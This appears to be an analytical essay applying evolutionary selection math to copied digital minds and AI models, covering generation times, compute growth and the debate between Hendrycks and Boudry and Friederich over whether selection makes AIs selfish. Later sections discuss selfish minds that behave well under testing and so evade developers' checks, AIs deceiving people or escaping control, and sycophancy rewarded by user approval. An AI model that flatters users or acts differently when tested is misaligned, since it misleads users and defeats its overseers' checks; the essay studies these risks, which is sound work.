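As before, w is the number of copies or offspring an individual leaves. Waples (2023), in *Partitioning variance in reproductive success, within years and across lifetimes*, explains that I sets an upper limit on the rate of adaptation, and *The opportunity for sexual selection and the evolution of non-responsiveness to pesticides* notes that the limit applies to every other trait too. It follows from the Price equation. If copying is exact, the average of a trait z changes by Cov(w, z) / w̄. A covariance is the correlation ρ multiplied by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of w divided by w̄ is √I. So

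Δz̄ = ρ × √I × (standard deviation of z)

Since ρ lies between −1 and 1, one round of selection can't move the average of any trait by more than √I standard deviations. For the four minds in the first Price equation example, I is 0.125, which gives a limit of 3.95 points. Selection lowered the average by 3.75 points, close to the limit, because spending on other things had a correlation of −0.95 with the number of copies. For A and B at equal shares, the limit is only about 0.026 standard deviations.

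*Bateman's principles and human sex roles* (Brown, Laland and Borgerhoff Mulder, 2009) compiles the mean and variance of men's and women's numbers of children in 18 populations. Dividing each variance by the squared mean gives I, which ranges from 0.06 for Ache women in Paraguay to 2.6 for men in nineteenth-century Sweden. I is below 1 for 32 of the 36 groups. Its median is about 0.37, which limits the shift to about 0.6 standard deviations per generation.

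The actual shift is usually much smaller. Ferguson and Fairbairn (2001) stress in *Is selection ready when opportunity knocks?* that selection requires an I above zero, but that an I above zero doesn't guarantee selection, since the differences in reproduction may be unrelated to the trait. Many of these differences are due to luck, so Waples subtracts 1/w̄, the value expected if children arrived at random. The American women in Brown and colleagues' table averaged 2.0 children with a variance of 1.8, so their I is 0.45, slightly less than the 0.5 that chance alone would produce.

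Having two parents weakens selection further. In an example from *Mating Systems and Strategies* (Shuster and Wade 2003), a breeder picks the males with the longest tails but picks females at random. Half of the offspring's genes then come from mothers the breeder didn't choose for tail length, which halves the total selection on that trait. A copied mind has only one parent, so selection isn't weakened in this way.

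Suppose an owner tests N minds, deletes all but one, and fills their computers with N copies of it. The average w is 1 and the variance is N − 1, so I is also N − 1. With a million minds, √I is about 1,000, but no trait can move by 1,000 standard deviations, because no mind in the million is that far from the average. Selection is then limited by how much the candidates differ, since the owner can make as many copies of the winner as there are computers.

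### Choosing the best of a million

If performance follows a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 candidates is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. The best of a million is about 4.9 above it, and the best of a billion about 6.1. Each thousandfold increase in candidates therefore raises the expected best by less than the one before.

The million candidates might come from training experiments like those Shulman describes. Hanson, quoted on Marginal Revolution, expects successful emulations to accept high failure rates among trainees.

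An owner who selects only for performance can still shift values that correlate with it. If a value has a correlation of 0.1 with performance, the best of a million candidates should have about 0.1 × 4.9, or 0.49, standard deviations more of that value than the average candidate. The best of 1,000 should have about 0.32 more. Even with a correlation this weak, one round of selection can therefore shift a value about as far as one generation of selection could shift a trait in the median human population if the trait were perfectly correlated with reproductive success and perfectly inherited.

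But the result of copying a single winner is uncertain. With a correlation of 0.1, performance explains only 1% of the variance in the value, so there is about a 31% chance that the best performer out of a million has less of the value than the average candidate. If the owner keeps the best 1,000 and copies them equally, the average shift is smaller, about 0.34 standard deviations, but it is almost certain to be in the expected direction. This also keeps nearly all of the variation in the value for the next round, whereas copying one winner leaves none.

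Noise in the tests makes all of these shifts smaller. The table covers the case where the value has a correlation of 0.1 with true performance and the owner chooses the candidate with the best score.

| Share of the variance in scores that reflects true performance | Correlation of the value with the score | Shift from the best of 1,000 | Shift from the best of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
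| 50% | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| 10% | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The shifts are in standard deviations of the value. The correlation is proportional to the square root of the share in the first column, so selecting on a test whose variance is 90% noise still produces nearly a third of the full shift.

Owners can reduce noise by testing each candidate several times, but then they can test fewer candidates with the same computers. Suppose an owner can run a million tests, and only 10% of the variance in single-test scores reflects true performance.

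| Candidates | Tests for each | Winner's expected lead in true performance (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.2 |

The owner does better with 10,000 candidates than with a million, so the tradeoff between number and quality has come back in the testing.

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. It may be close to zero for preferences like most of those Zhou and Ackerman tested, in which case the expected shift would be too. A standard deviation may also be small if the candidates are all retrained versions of one mind.

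### Where the tradeoff returns

Even if copying software takes no resources, running it takes a computer, so computing power becomes the scarce resource. Suppose a parent has 1,000 units of computing power, running each offspring takes 1 unit, and training takes 3. The parent can run 250 offspring if each needs its own training, or 997 if it trains one and copies it. But if training takes 500 units, the copying lineage can run only 500 copies in the first round, while a rival that uses an existing template can run 1,000.

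This sacrifice is temporary unless the training soon goes out of date. It is also smaller per copy in large lineages. Training that costs 500 times as much as making one copy adds 50% to the cost of each copy if there are 1,000 copies, but only 0.05% if there are a million. Expensive training therefore favors making very many copies of a few templates, which makes luck more important.

Quality can also require more hardware for every copy, which brings back the middle term in Becker and Lewis's formula. If a larger mind does 10% more work but needs 20% more hardware and electricity, it produces about 8% less per computer, so a smaller, less able rival could outcompete it. Values can also increase the computing each copy needs. If a scruple makes a mind use 5% more computing on every task, it does about 95 tasks for every 100 that a rival does on the same machine, which puts it almost exactly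 in B's position.

There is also a tradeoff between speed and numbers. Shulman notes that emulations could run faster than human brains. If the computing a mind needs is proportional to its speed, ten computers could run ten minds at normal speed or one mind ten times as fast. The fast mind suits an urgent job whose steps must be done in order, while the ten minds suit work they can divide. Both arrangements might earn the same income, but counting copies would make the slow minds' values look ten times as common. When minds run at different speeds, we should therefore compare how many computers each lineage controls.

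### Why free copying would push wages down

Suppose a copy of a digital worker earns 100 a week and the computer it runs on rents for 60. Anyone who can copy the worker makes a profit of 40 a week on each copy, so people keep making more. If nobody can build more computers, the people making copies bid against one another until the rent reaches 100. If builders can supply more computers at 60 each, the extra workers compete for jobs until the wage falls to 60. Either way, the wage ends up just covering the cost of running the copy. Economists call this a subsistence wage, though for a digital mind it pays for hardware and electricity instead of food.

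Bostrom makes the same argument about whole economies. Average income has risen over the past two centuries because the economy has grown faster than the population, and he attributes this partly to how slowly humans reproduce and how few children they want. Copying could reverse that rise almost instantly. If the number of minds doubled every week and the economy doubled every 13 weeks, income per mind would fall by a factor of about 4,000 over those 13 weeks. In practice, the minds would run out of computers long before income fell that far. Even colonizing space at the speed of light wouldn't help for long, because reachable resources would grow only as a power of time, while an unrestricted population grows exponentially.

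Hanson reaches the same conclusion in Overcoming Bias' *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*. He expects an economy of digital minds to double every few months or faster, but notes that people could make new minds much faster than that. If regulation allowed it, wages would soon fall to subsistence, and digital minds could then die of poverty, disease and war as easily as people did several centuries ago. He expects this to make selection much stronger. (A commenter asks whether a virtual world couldn't easily prevent disease.)

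Subsistence wages matter for selection because they leave a mind no surplus to spend on acting on its values. A mind that earns 100 and spends 5 on art can easily keep its computer if the rent is 60, but it can't if the rent is 98.

What happens to lineages A and B then depends heavily on who can borrow. Suppose each instance earns 100 a round. A's 500 instances have 50,000 to spend on computers, and B's have 47,500 after paying for art. Together they bid the rent of the 1,000 computers up to 97.5 each, and B gets 487 of them, as in the original example. Now suppose investors lend to anyone who wants to run more copies of A. The borrowers can offer almost 100 for each computer, because each copy of A earns enough to repay that. An instance of B that has to pay its own rent has only 95, so B could lose every computer in a single round. If B's instances pool their money, they can still rent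 475 computers in that round, and B shrinks by 5% a round from there.

The argument for subsistence wages rests on several assumptions, including free entry, which means that anyone can copy a good worker and rent computers to run the copies. If a single firm owns the best template, it can limit the number of copies and keep their wages high. Patents and copyrights might protect such a firm, but Shulman expects an unprecedented incentive for piracy, because emulation labor would make up a much larger share of a business's costs than any software does today.

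The workers also have to be close substitutes. If one lineage does surgery 20% better than any other, it can charge up to about 20% more before patients switch. The premium disappears if the lineage's own copies compete with each other for the same patients, so a unique skill protects wages only when somebody limits the number of copies.

Finally, there must be no other limits on copying. Bostrom points out that a government that guaranteed every emulation a minimum income would have to limit reproduction, because otherwise the program would soon go bankrupt, however fast the economy grew.

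Even if all these assumptions hold, only wages fall to subsistence. The owners of the computers, some of whom may be digital minds, receive the rent. If B owned its 500 computers outright, rising rents couldn't force it off them, and it could keep spending 5% of its income on art as long as its property was secure. Its share of the computers would still fall if A put all its income into building more.

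## Convert generations into calendar time

Rents and incomes determine how many computers A and B hold after one round of copying, but a round could last an hour or a year. To calculate when the outcome would occur, we need to know how many rounds it takes and how long each one lasts.

The number of rounds follows from A's odds, which are the number of A minds divided by the number of B minds. With s again standing for B's disadvantage of 0.05, each round multiplies the odds by 1/(1 − s), about 1.053. Taking logarithms gives the number of rounds, n:

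n = (ln final odds − ln starting odds) / ln(1/(1 − s))

The number of rounds is the change in log-odds divided by the natural logarithm of the fitness ratio. If A rises from 1% to 99% of the computers, its odds go from 1/99 to 99. That is a factor of 9,801, which has a natural logarithm of 9.19. The fitness ratio is 1/0.95, which has a natural logarithm of 0.0513. A therefore needs 9.19/0.0513, or about 179 rounds.

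| B's disadvantage per round | Rounds for A to go from 1% to 99% | At 25 years a round | At a month | At a day | At an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,186 | 230,000 years | 765 years | 25 years | 1 year |
| 1% | 914 | 23,000 years | 76 years | 2.5 years | 38 days |
| 5% | 179 | 4,500 years | 15 years | 6 months | 1 week |
| 20% | 41 | 1,000 years | 3.4 years | 41 days | 2 days |

If digital minds are copied every hour, selection removes a value that carries a 0.1% disadvantage per round about a thousand times faster than it removes a value with a 20% disadvantage per generation from a human population. So the length of a round matters at least as much as the size of the disadvantage, and is probably harder to guess.

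The formula assumes exact copying and a constant disadvantage. The disadvantage could easily stay constant for a week, but probably not for 4,500 years. Copying errors matter even over short periods. If one A copy in a thousand turns into a B each round, A's share levels off at 98% and never reaches 99%.

### Why a generation lasts longer than copying does

Values can't affect the number of copies until the minds have done something, so a round of selection can take much longer than the seconds an operator needs to copy a file. If customers pay at the end of the month, B's spending on art can't reduce its number of copies before then. Copying both lineages every second in the meantime would enlarge them equally or change their shares by chance.

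On fixed hardware, a new copy also has to take over a computer that another instance is using. Somebody has to delete that instance, wait for it to finish a job, or wait for its lease to run out. If the average instance keeps its computer for a month, the population turns over about once a month, however fast the file copies.

Counting copies can overstate the number of generations. An owner who starts one of Shulman's short-lived copies every hour runs about 720 in a month, but they all come from one saved state and belong to the same generation. The next generation starts only when the owner replaces the saved state.

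The slowest step therefore depends on what is being copied and why. The round lengths in this table are assumptions, and the last column applies A's 5% advantage.

| What the operator copies | Slowest step | Length of a round | Time for A to go from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for an agent that does short tasks | Finishing a task | 10 minutes | 30 hours |
| The saved state of an emulation that does office work | Waiting for results to show | 1 month | 15 years |
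| A specification that a firm uses for one model after another | Developing and releasing the next model | 2 months | 30 years |
| A mind on a computer with a yearly lease | The end of the lease | 1 year | 179 years |

How much work has to come first also depends on how noisy the results are. Suppose a task takes an hour, and luck makes earnings vary so much that their standard deviation is as large as A's average. A's 5% lead is then only a twentieth of a standard deviation. After every task, the owner deletes the lower-earning half of the instances and copies the rest. When the two lineages are equally common, about 51% of A's instances survive each round, compared with 49% of B's. That difference takes A from 1% to 99% of the instances in about 230 rounds, or just under ten days.

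If the owner waits until each instance has finished 100 tasks, much of the luck averages out, and 60% of A's instances survive compared with 40% of B's. A then needs only about 23 rounds, but each round lasts 100 hours, so the process takes more than three months. Copying more often is faster, even though each round of selection relies on less evidence, as long as every instance finishes at least one task per round.

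Hourly copying is also riskier for A. If A starts with ten of the 1,000 computers, it dies out by chance about 45% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% of the time if the owner waits for 100 tasks before copying.

Short rounds also select against values whose benefits come late. Suppose honesty immediately costs a lineage 1% of its income but brings in repeat customers a month later. With monthly rounds, the honest lineage is 1% behind when those customers arrive, but with hourly rounds it has been through 720 rounds by then, and its size relative to its rivals has fallen to 0.07% of what it was.

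### Could many generations pass within minutes?

In a story he labels hypothetical, Hendrycks imagines several AI generations passing within minutes, and millions or billions within a human lifetime. Over 80 years, a million generations would last 42 minutes each, and a billion would last about 2.5 seconds each.

Many tasks take less than 42 minutes, so a million generations is possible for agents whose work somebody can score immediately. Two and a half seconds is enough to answer a short question. It is not enough for a difference in saving, loyalty or generosity to change anyone's income. Moving the file could take longer than that too. If a template fills a terabyte and the network carries ten gigabytes a second, one copy takes 100 seconds. (An operator who changes only the instructions, and leaves the weights where they are, avoids this delay.)

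Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a generation. Hendrycks has in mind AIs' rapid edits to their own code. Edits produce new variants, but selection acts on those variants only after they have had time to succeed or fail. A thousand untested edits an hour would change values through the transmission term of the Price equation. That change could be large and fast, but it needn't be toward the values that lead to the most copying.

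Faster hardware gives Hendrycks a better argument. An emulation that ran a thousand times as fast as a brain would do a month of work in 44 minutes. That shortens the round if the work is proving theorems or checking a year of existing accounts. It shortens the round much less for a sales agent, because customers still take a month to decide.

### How often developers replace models now

Today's AI developers replace their main models every two or three months. According to release dates compiled by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, the five versions of Claude Opus that followed Opus 4 came out 42 to 111 days apart, averaging 74. The five versions of GPT that followed GPT-5, counting the coding model GPT-5.3 Codex, came out 28 to 98 days apart, averaging 52. If each release were one round and one developer's values had A's advantage, those values would take 25 to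 36 years to go from 1% to 99%.

These intervals are closer to an upper bound on generation time than to a best guess, because developers can test internal versions and change instructions between releases.

Leads in capability are also short. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of language models, for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead has changed hands 17 times since GPT-4 lost it in early 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

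Seven weeks is too short for a lineage with a 5% advantage per round to take over. Starting from 1% of the computers, it would reach about 11% with daily rounds and 1.4% with weekly rounds. A capability index is at best a rough guide to which model is ahead, because the best-scoring model may not have the most copies.

But a value can keep spreading after a developer retires the model that carried it. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index by November 2026, and they came from the same two developers as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4. If a developer trains every model to the same specification, its models' short leads can add up to a long lead for the values in that specification.

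### Replacing minds and adding minds

In all these cases, A gains the computers that B loses. When builders keep adding computers, both lineages can grow, and the arithmetic changes. Suppose each lineage owns its computers, keeps them running, and uses its income to build more. A invests everything and B invests 95% as much, because of its spending on art. B's growth rate is then 95% of A's, so B doubles 0.95n times while A doubles n times. B's size relative to A, compared with where it started, is

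2^(0.95n) / 2^n = 2^(−0.05n)

B falls behind by about 3.4% each time A doubles, whether the doubling takes a day or a century. The gap now depends only on how much A grows, regardless of the number of rounds of copying.

The two cases differ greatly. If A and B rent all their computers again each month, B shrinks by 46% relative to A in a year (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54). If they own their computers, B's loss depends on how quickly A can build more.

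Epoch AI has estimated that speed for AI chips. It finds that the computing capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, though growth now looks slower. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the latest year's increase at 2.6-fold for raw computing power, but 4.6-fold for "agentic inference capacity".

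That second figure is closer to what we want because it estimates how many requests from AI agents the chips could serve at the same time. The news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 and compares all chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026 with all those sold up to a year earlier. The estimate comes from a model of the hardware, and when Epoch tested one recent Nvidia chip, the GB300, on a real language model, the chip handled only about half the calculated load. Epoch also expects growth to slow. By its model, one GB300 does the work of eight older H200 chips, but the next chip, the VR200, should do the work of only about 2.2 GB300s.

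Forecasts for a population of digital minds are of much faster growth. Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias of a doubling every few months or faster, and Shulman writes of one every few weeks or less. Both figures are assumptions about an economy that doesn't exist, and they aren't independent, because Shulman takes his from models by Hanson and others.

| How fast A doubles | Where the figure comes from | B's loss relative to A in a year |
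|---|---|---|
| Every 9 months | Growth in raw AI computing power, 2025–2026 | 4.7% |
| Every 5.5 months | Growth in agentic inference capacity, 2025–2026 | 7.3% |
| Every 3 months | Assumption, one reading of Hanson's "few months" | 13% |
| Every 3 weeks | Assumption, one reading of Shulman's "few weeks" | 45% |

The first two rows show limits on how fast all AI agents together could multiply if each agent's computing needs stayed the same. More efficient software would let them multiply faster. A single group of agents can also grow much faster than the hardware by taking capacity from other uses. In October 2026, Epoch reported that OpenAI's researchers were doubling their use of coding agents roughly every month, measured at the prices outside customers pay.

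Actual differences between firms can be larger than B's disadvantage. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If that gap lasted, the ratio of Anthropic's spending to OpenAI's would grow by a third each year. With that advantage, a firm would take about 32 years to go from 1% to 99% of its and its rival's combined spending. It is hard to imagine either growth rate lasting that long.

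### The number of doublings is limited

Growth must eventually stop, which limits how far B can fall behind. If A's resources grow by a factor G and B's value reduces B's investment by a fraction c, the ratio of B to A falls to G^(−c) times its starting level. The examples below start from humanity's present energy use of about 2 × 10¹³ watts and assume that the number of minds is proportional to the energy they can use.

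| Where growth stops | Growth factor | Doublings | Ratio to A at a 5% cost | Ratio to A at a 1% cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the light of the Sun | 2 × 10¹³ | 44 | 22% | 74% |
| A galaxy of 100 billion suns | 2 × 10²⁴ | 81 | 6% | 57% |
| A billion such galaxies | 2 × 10³³ | 111 | 2% | 46% |
| The same, with computers 5 million times as efficient | 10⁴⁰ | 133 | 1% | 40% |

Even after A grows by a factor of 10⁴⁰, B has grown by a factor of about 10³⁸, which leaves its ratio to A at about 1% of the starting value. A lineage that grows 1% more slowly than A keeps about 40% of its starting ratio. If A starts with 1% of the computers, it finishes with only about half. To reach 99% through growth alone, A would need 265 doublings, about twice as many as growth by 10⁴⁰ provides.

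A lineage loses far more ground when its values divert a large share of its resources from investment. If it invests only half as much as A, its ratio to A would fall to 10⁻²⁰ of the starting value. In a race into empty space, the limit on doublings therefore protects lineages whose values divert few resources, but it hardly helps those that divert many.

At the recent growth rate of raw computing power, 133 doublings would take about 96 years. They would take about 33 years if A doubled every three months, and fewer than eight if it doubled every three weeks. None of these rates could last that long, because distance would slow growth. In Bostrom's case of colonists spreading at the speed of light, resources grow only as about the square of time, so each doubling takes about 41% of the time already passed. That is 410 years after the first thousand years, and 410,000 years after the first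 million. The formula may also exaggerate B's loss at that stage, since extra investment can't push A's ships past the speed of light.

### When growth ends

What happens next depends on who owns the computers. Suppose both lineages own theirs, their property is secure, and replacing worn-out machines takes 60% of their income. A can no longer build more computers, so it gains nothing from its extra investment. Either lineage could spend the other 40% on art forever without losing a computer, and their shares would stay as they were when growth ended. B would no longer be at a disadvantage, even if nobody had agreed to stop competing.

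If somebody instead auctions the computers to the highest bidders every month, as in the original example with its fixed stock of 1,000, B again loses 5% relative to A each round. Over ninety rounds, or seven and a half years, its ratio to A would fall by another factor of a hundred, as much as it fell during all 133 doublings.

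## Ask who chooses which minds are copied

So far A and B have competed only through what they earn and own, and nobody has preferred one to the other. Suppose instead that patrons who like art control some of the 1,000 computers, and that B leaves 110 copies on those computers for every 100 that A leaves. On the other computers, B still leaves 95 for every 100. B gains on A overall if the patrons control more than a third of the computers.

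The Price equation has no term for the chooser. It is the same whether a market, a breeder or an accident caused minds with some trait to leave more copies. But to predict the slope we need to know who chooses, because a chooser can turn B's disadvantage into an advantage. The debate over whether selection will make AIs selfish is largely about who will do the choosing.

### Hendrycks's argument

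Hendrycks argues from three premises:

1. AI agents will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.
2. Competition among firms and among states will largely decide which kinds spread, and those who hold back will lose to those who don't.
3. Selection tends to favor selfish behavior, and the special circumstances in which altruism pays are unlikely to protect people from AIs.

He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones.

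He supports the third premise partly by arguing that an agent with weaker constraints has more options. An agent willing to break the law may seldom do so, but it can take opportunities that a law-abiding agent has to pass up. Suppose one task in a hundred offers such an opportunity, and taking it earns five times the usual pay. The unscrupulous agent then earns 104 for every 100 that the law-abiding one earns, an advantage nearly as large as A's over B. Now suppose the police catch it one time in ten and fine it fifty times the usual pay. The expected fine cancels its earnings from the crime, leaving it with only 99. Which agent selection favors therefore depends on enforcement as well as on the agents themselves.

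Hendrycks calls an agent selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. His example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat the ant and the parasite. A worker bee that dies defending its hive is altruistic as an individual but selfish as a carrier of information, because its relatives carry much of the same information. An AI that helps other AIs but not people also counts as selfish. Hendrycks adds that selfish agents don't always preserve themselves or seek power, since doing either can sometimes reduce their fitness.

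This definition makes the third premise easier to accept and less alarming. A tutoring program that schools buy because pupils learn more from it also spreads its own information. The danger lies in spreading "at the expense of others", so the argument needs evidence that behavior harmful to people leads to more copies.

### Breeders and their dogs

Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they think the conditions are too weak to support predictions about selfishness. They borrow Godfrey-Smith's Darwinian space, which places populations along several dimensions, including copy fidelity, how smoothly fitness changes when a design changes slightly, and how far success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck. Populations near one corner are textbook cases of Darwinian evolution. Empires and most computer viruses are farther away, because empires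 grow without clearly having offspring and these viruses spread without mutating.

Boudry and Friederich think the most important dimension for AI is how far intelligent agents direct the process. Designers can direct which variants arise and which survive. Boudry and Friederich consider directing survival more consequential, because even random variation leads to different results when someone chooses the survivors for a purpose.

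They compare AI to domesticated animals. The usual test of domestication is whether people control reproduction, and by that test house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Dogs pass more easily, because breeders have selected many kinds for meekness and obedience, and a dog that attacks people may be killed or kept from breeding. These dogs meet Lewontin's conditions, since they vary, inherit their temperaments and leave different numbers of puppies, yet they have become less aggressive. On this view, today's AIs are domesticated too, because people decided to build and release GPT-5, rather than GPT-4 producing it by competing with other models in the wild.

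A "domesticated" AI can still be dangerous. Some breeders want aggressive dogs, and an army could select AIs for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the outcome depends on what the breeders want.

In a shorter version of the argument, which he wrote alone, Boudry points out that thousands of years of breeding have not fully removed the wild instincts of domesticated animals. Dogs still bite, and sheep still struggle when frightened. Domesticating an AI seems easier because it has no wild ancestor whose instincts a breeder must suppress. But language models learn from text written by people, who are products of natural selection, so they can pick up descriptions of selfishness and selfish habits without having evolved to be selfish.

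### Breeders who have to compete

In an appendix, Hendrycks anticipated the comparison with breeding. He argues that developers may be formally in control, but competition limits what they can choose without falling behind. If a developer selects the AI that will keep it ahead of its rivals, competition in effect determines the choice. A careful developer can breed selfishness out of its agents and then lose to a firm that didn't. Developers also find selection harder after release, once other systems depend on an agent.

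Hendrycks also argues that if selection among AIs occurs at all, a critic can call it negligible only by showing that it is weak. He takes this to mean that AIs adapt slowly, there are few different agents, and there is little competition. The earlier sections partly support him, since the selection term shrinks with the variance, but they also show that strong selection can still favor harmless values.

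Boudry and Friederich reply that fierce competition can make products safer. Airlines compete for passengers who want to be safe, and flying has become much safer. After the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy per unit generated, although some critics had predicted that competing operators would skimp on safety. Customers, regulators and courts helped to reward safety in these industries.

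They concede that AI differs in two ways, but they don't think either difference favors selfishness in particular. Regulators can list all the ways a reactor might fail, but AI has too many uses for that, and even its developers understand little of how it works inside. Farmers bred crops for centuries without knowing about genes, though new potato varieties were occasionally poisonous.

Aviation seems a better guide to some risks than to others, because a crash is hard to miss and its victims are the airline's own customers. An AI that deceives a third party to give its owner an advantage may please the owner, and a customer harmed by an AI's flattery may still rate it highly. We can expect markets to select against harms that buyers notice and dislike, but much less reliably against other harms.

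### What turns on the word "natural"

Much of the dispute is about terminology. Boudry and Friederich say that whether artificial breeding counts as natural selection is only a matter of words. Hendrycks doesn't find the distinction between artificial and natural selection useful, and he cites Godfrey-Smith, who regards it as theoretically unimportant within biology. All of them could use the same equation to describe selection among wild animals, domestic breeds and chatbots.

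Boudry and Friederich are right, though, that the broad definition can't support a conclusion drawn from the narrow one. Wild animals tend to be selfish because nobody rewarded them for being anything else. AIs also undergo selection in the broad sense, but we can't infer from this that they will be selfish. Hendrycks needs a separate argument that whoever chooses which AIs are copied will reward the same traits that selection favors in the wild, and his claims about competition provide it.

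The remaining disagreement is about facts, such as how much freedom competition leaves developers. If a safer AI earns 1% less, a firm with a healthy profit margin can sell it anyway, and a regulator can require every firm to do the same. If it earns 30% less and rivals face no such rule, a firm that sells it may soon go out of business. Another disputed fact is whether developers can detect the traits they want to remove.

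Suppose selfish minds would leave 105 copies for every 100 that honest minds leave, but in each round the developer deletes the selfish minds that its tests catch. The selfish minds' share of the population then shrinks if the tests catch more than about 4.8% of them. Even poor tests can offset a small advantage when the developer repeats them every round.

But suppose the tests catch half of the ordinary selfish minds and only 2% of a rare kind that behaves well under testing. The ordinary kind leaves 52.5 copies and disappears quickly, so the tests remove most of the selfishness. The rare kind leaves 102.9, so it slowly gains on the honest minds. Because the tests favor the kind they rarely catch, it also grows from one in a million of the selfish minds to half of them in about 21 rounds, provided chance doesn't eliminate it first.

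Boudry and Friederich object that an AI would hide selfish motives only if it already had some, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good objection to stories about plotting AIs, but it has less force here because a mind might behave differently under testing for some unrelated reason, and the tests would still favor it. They also doubt that selfishness could build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. In the example, developers would need better tests to do that, because applying the old ones more strictly would only widen the rare kind's lead over the ordinary kind.

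### The 2026 exchange

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. This is close to the distinction between domesticated and feral AI, but they are more worried about breeder scenarios.

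Farmers bred cows for milk and sheep for wool, traits that don't help an animal outwit people, but developers breed AIs for cognitive ability, which might help AIs do so. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, reports that three researchers expect this breeding to increase AIs' ability to deceive people and escape control. They also note that harm doesn't require high intelligence, since the rabies virus has none and still manipulates mammals.

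In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that chess programs have long since surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance would have to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. The chess example shows that a program can be highly capable without being ambitious. It is weak evidence about how hard an ambitious program would be to control, because a chess program can act only on a chessboard, while an AI agent may have a bank account and access to other computers.

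Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also object that no single breeder is in charge, since anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. Boudry replies that dogs and crops had thousands of independent breeders too, and that varied tastes should lead to varied AIs. That holds if the tastes vary, but if all breeders also want more profit, selection will push all the AIs toward whatever raises profit, even as their styles diverge.

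Different choosers can also act on the same model one after another. Suppose developers reject some manipulative models, so that 80 reach the market for every 100 honest ones, and users then make 130 copies of each manipulative model for every 100 of each honest one. There are then 104 copies of manipulative models for every 100 copies of honest ones (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04), so manipulative models spread even though developers rejected some of them. If developers let only 70 through, there are 91 copies for every 100.

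Boudry accepts that users and platforms may select for engagement or for criminal purposes, but he blames human intentions for the result, as with cigarettes that tobacco companies designed to be addictive. He is right about the blame, but the cigarette example counts against him when estimating which values become common. It shows that a market can select for something that harms customers even when companies design the product deliberately and customers buy it willingly.

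Müller, Steels and Szathmáry added in *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026) that breeders can judge complex AIs only by their behavior, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Suppose a model fails badly once in a million tasks. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing a failure. A million instances that each do ten tasks a day would produce about ten failures a day.

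Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, grants that this is a risk, but points out that dog breeders also worked without understanding what was inside the animals. His more fundamental objection is that a gene has "interests" because its future numbers depend on its effects, whereas a deployed language model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. He quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who writes that selection in AI development acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems struggling to survive.

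That describes a model whose conversations nobody uses again. But developers train models on users' reactions, and keep or withdraw models partly based on what users think of them. So an answer that wins a user's approval by misleading them can affect the next model, even though the model that gave it has no desires.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem useful but think regulators can't apply it without measurable thresholds. They therefore propose assessing a deployment's capacity to evolve, alongside the usual checks for bias, deception and dangerous abilities.

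### What users and developers have favored so far

Hendrycks predicted in 2023 that rewarding AIs for answers people approve of would encourage sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Boudry also mentions sycophancy, but as a sign that AIs are thoroughly domesticated. Both sides think it has been selected for, but they disagree about whether to worry.

The clearest case came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed even bad ideas. The company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI explained in a post the following month, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that something was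 off, but OpenAI released the update because it had done well in automated tests and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

Both kinds of selection acted in this case. Users' approval favored the flattery, first in training and then in the trial, and the developer selected against it once the public complained. Boudry can fairly call the withdrawal an example of domestication. But this flattery was so obvious that people posted examples of it as jokes, and a subtler version might not have been withdrawn.

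Users' small preferences can add up over repeated rounds of training. Suppose half of a model's answers are flattering and half are frank, and users approve of 60% of the flattering answers and 50% of the frank ones. If the developer trains the next version to imitate only the approved answers, 55% of its answers will be flattering. After ten such rounds the share is 86%, although nobody asked for more flattery.

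Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026) shows that the direction in which this training moves a model depends on the covariance between agreeing with the user and the reward. This covariance closely resembles the selection term of the Price equation, applied to answers instead of minds.

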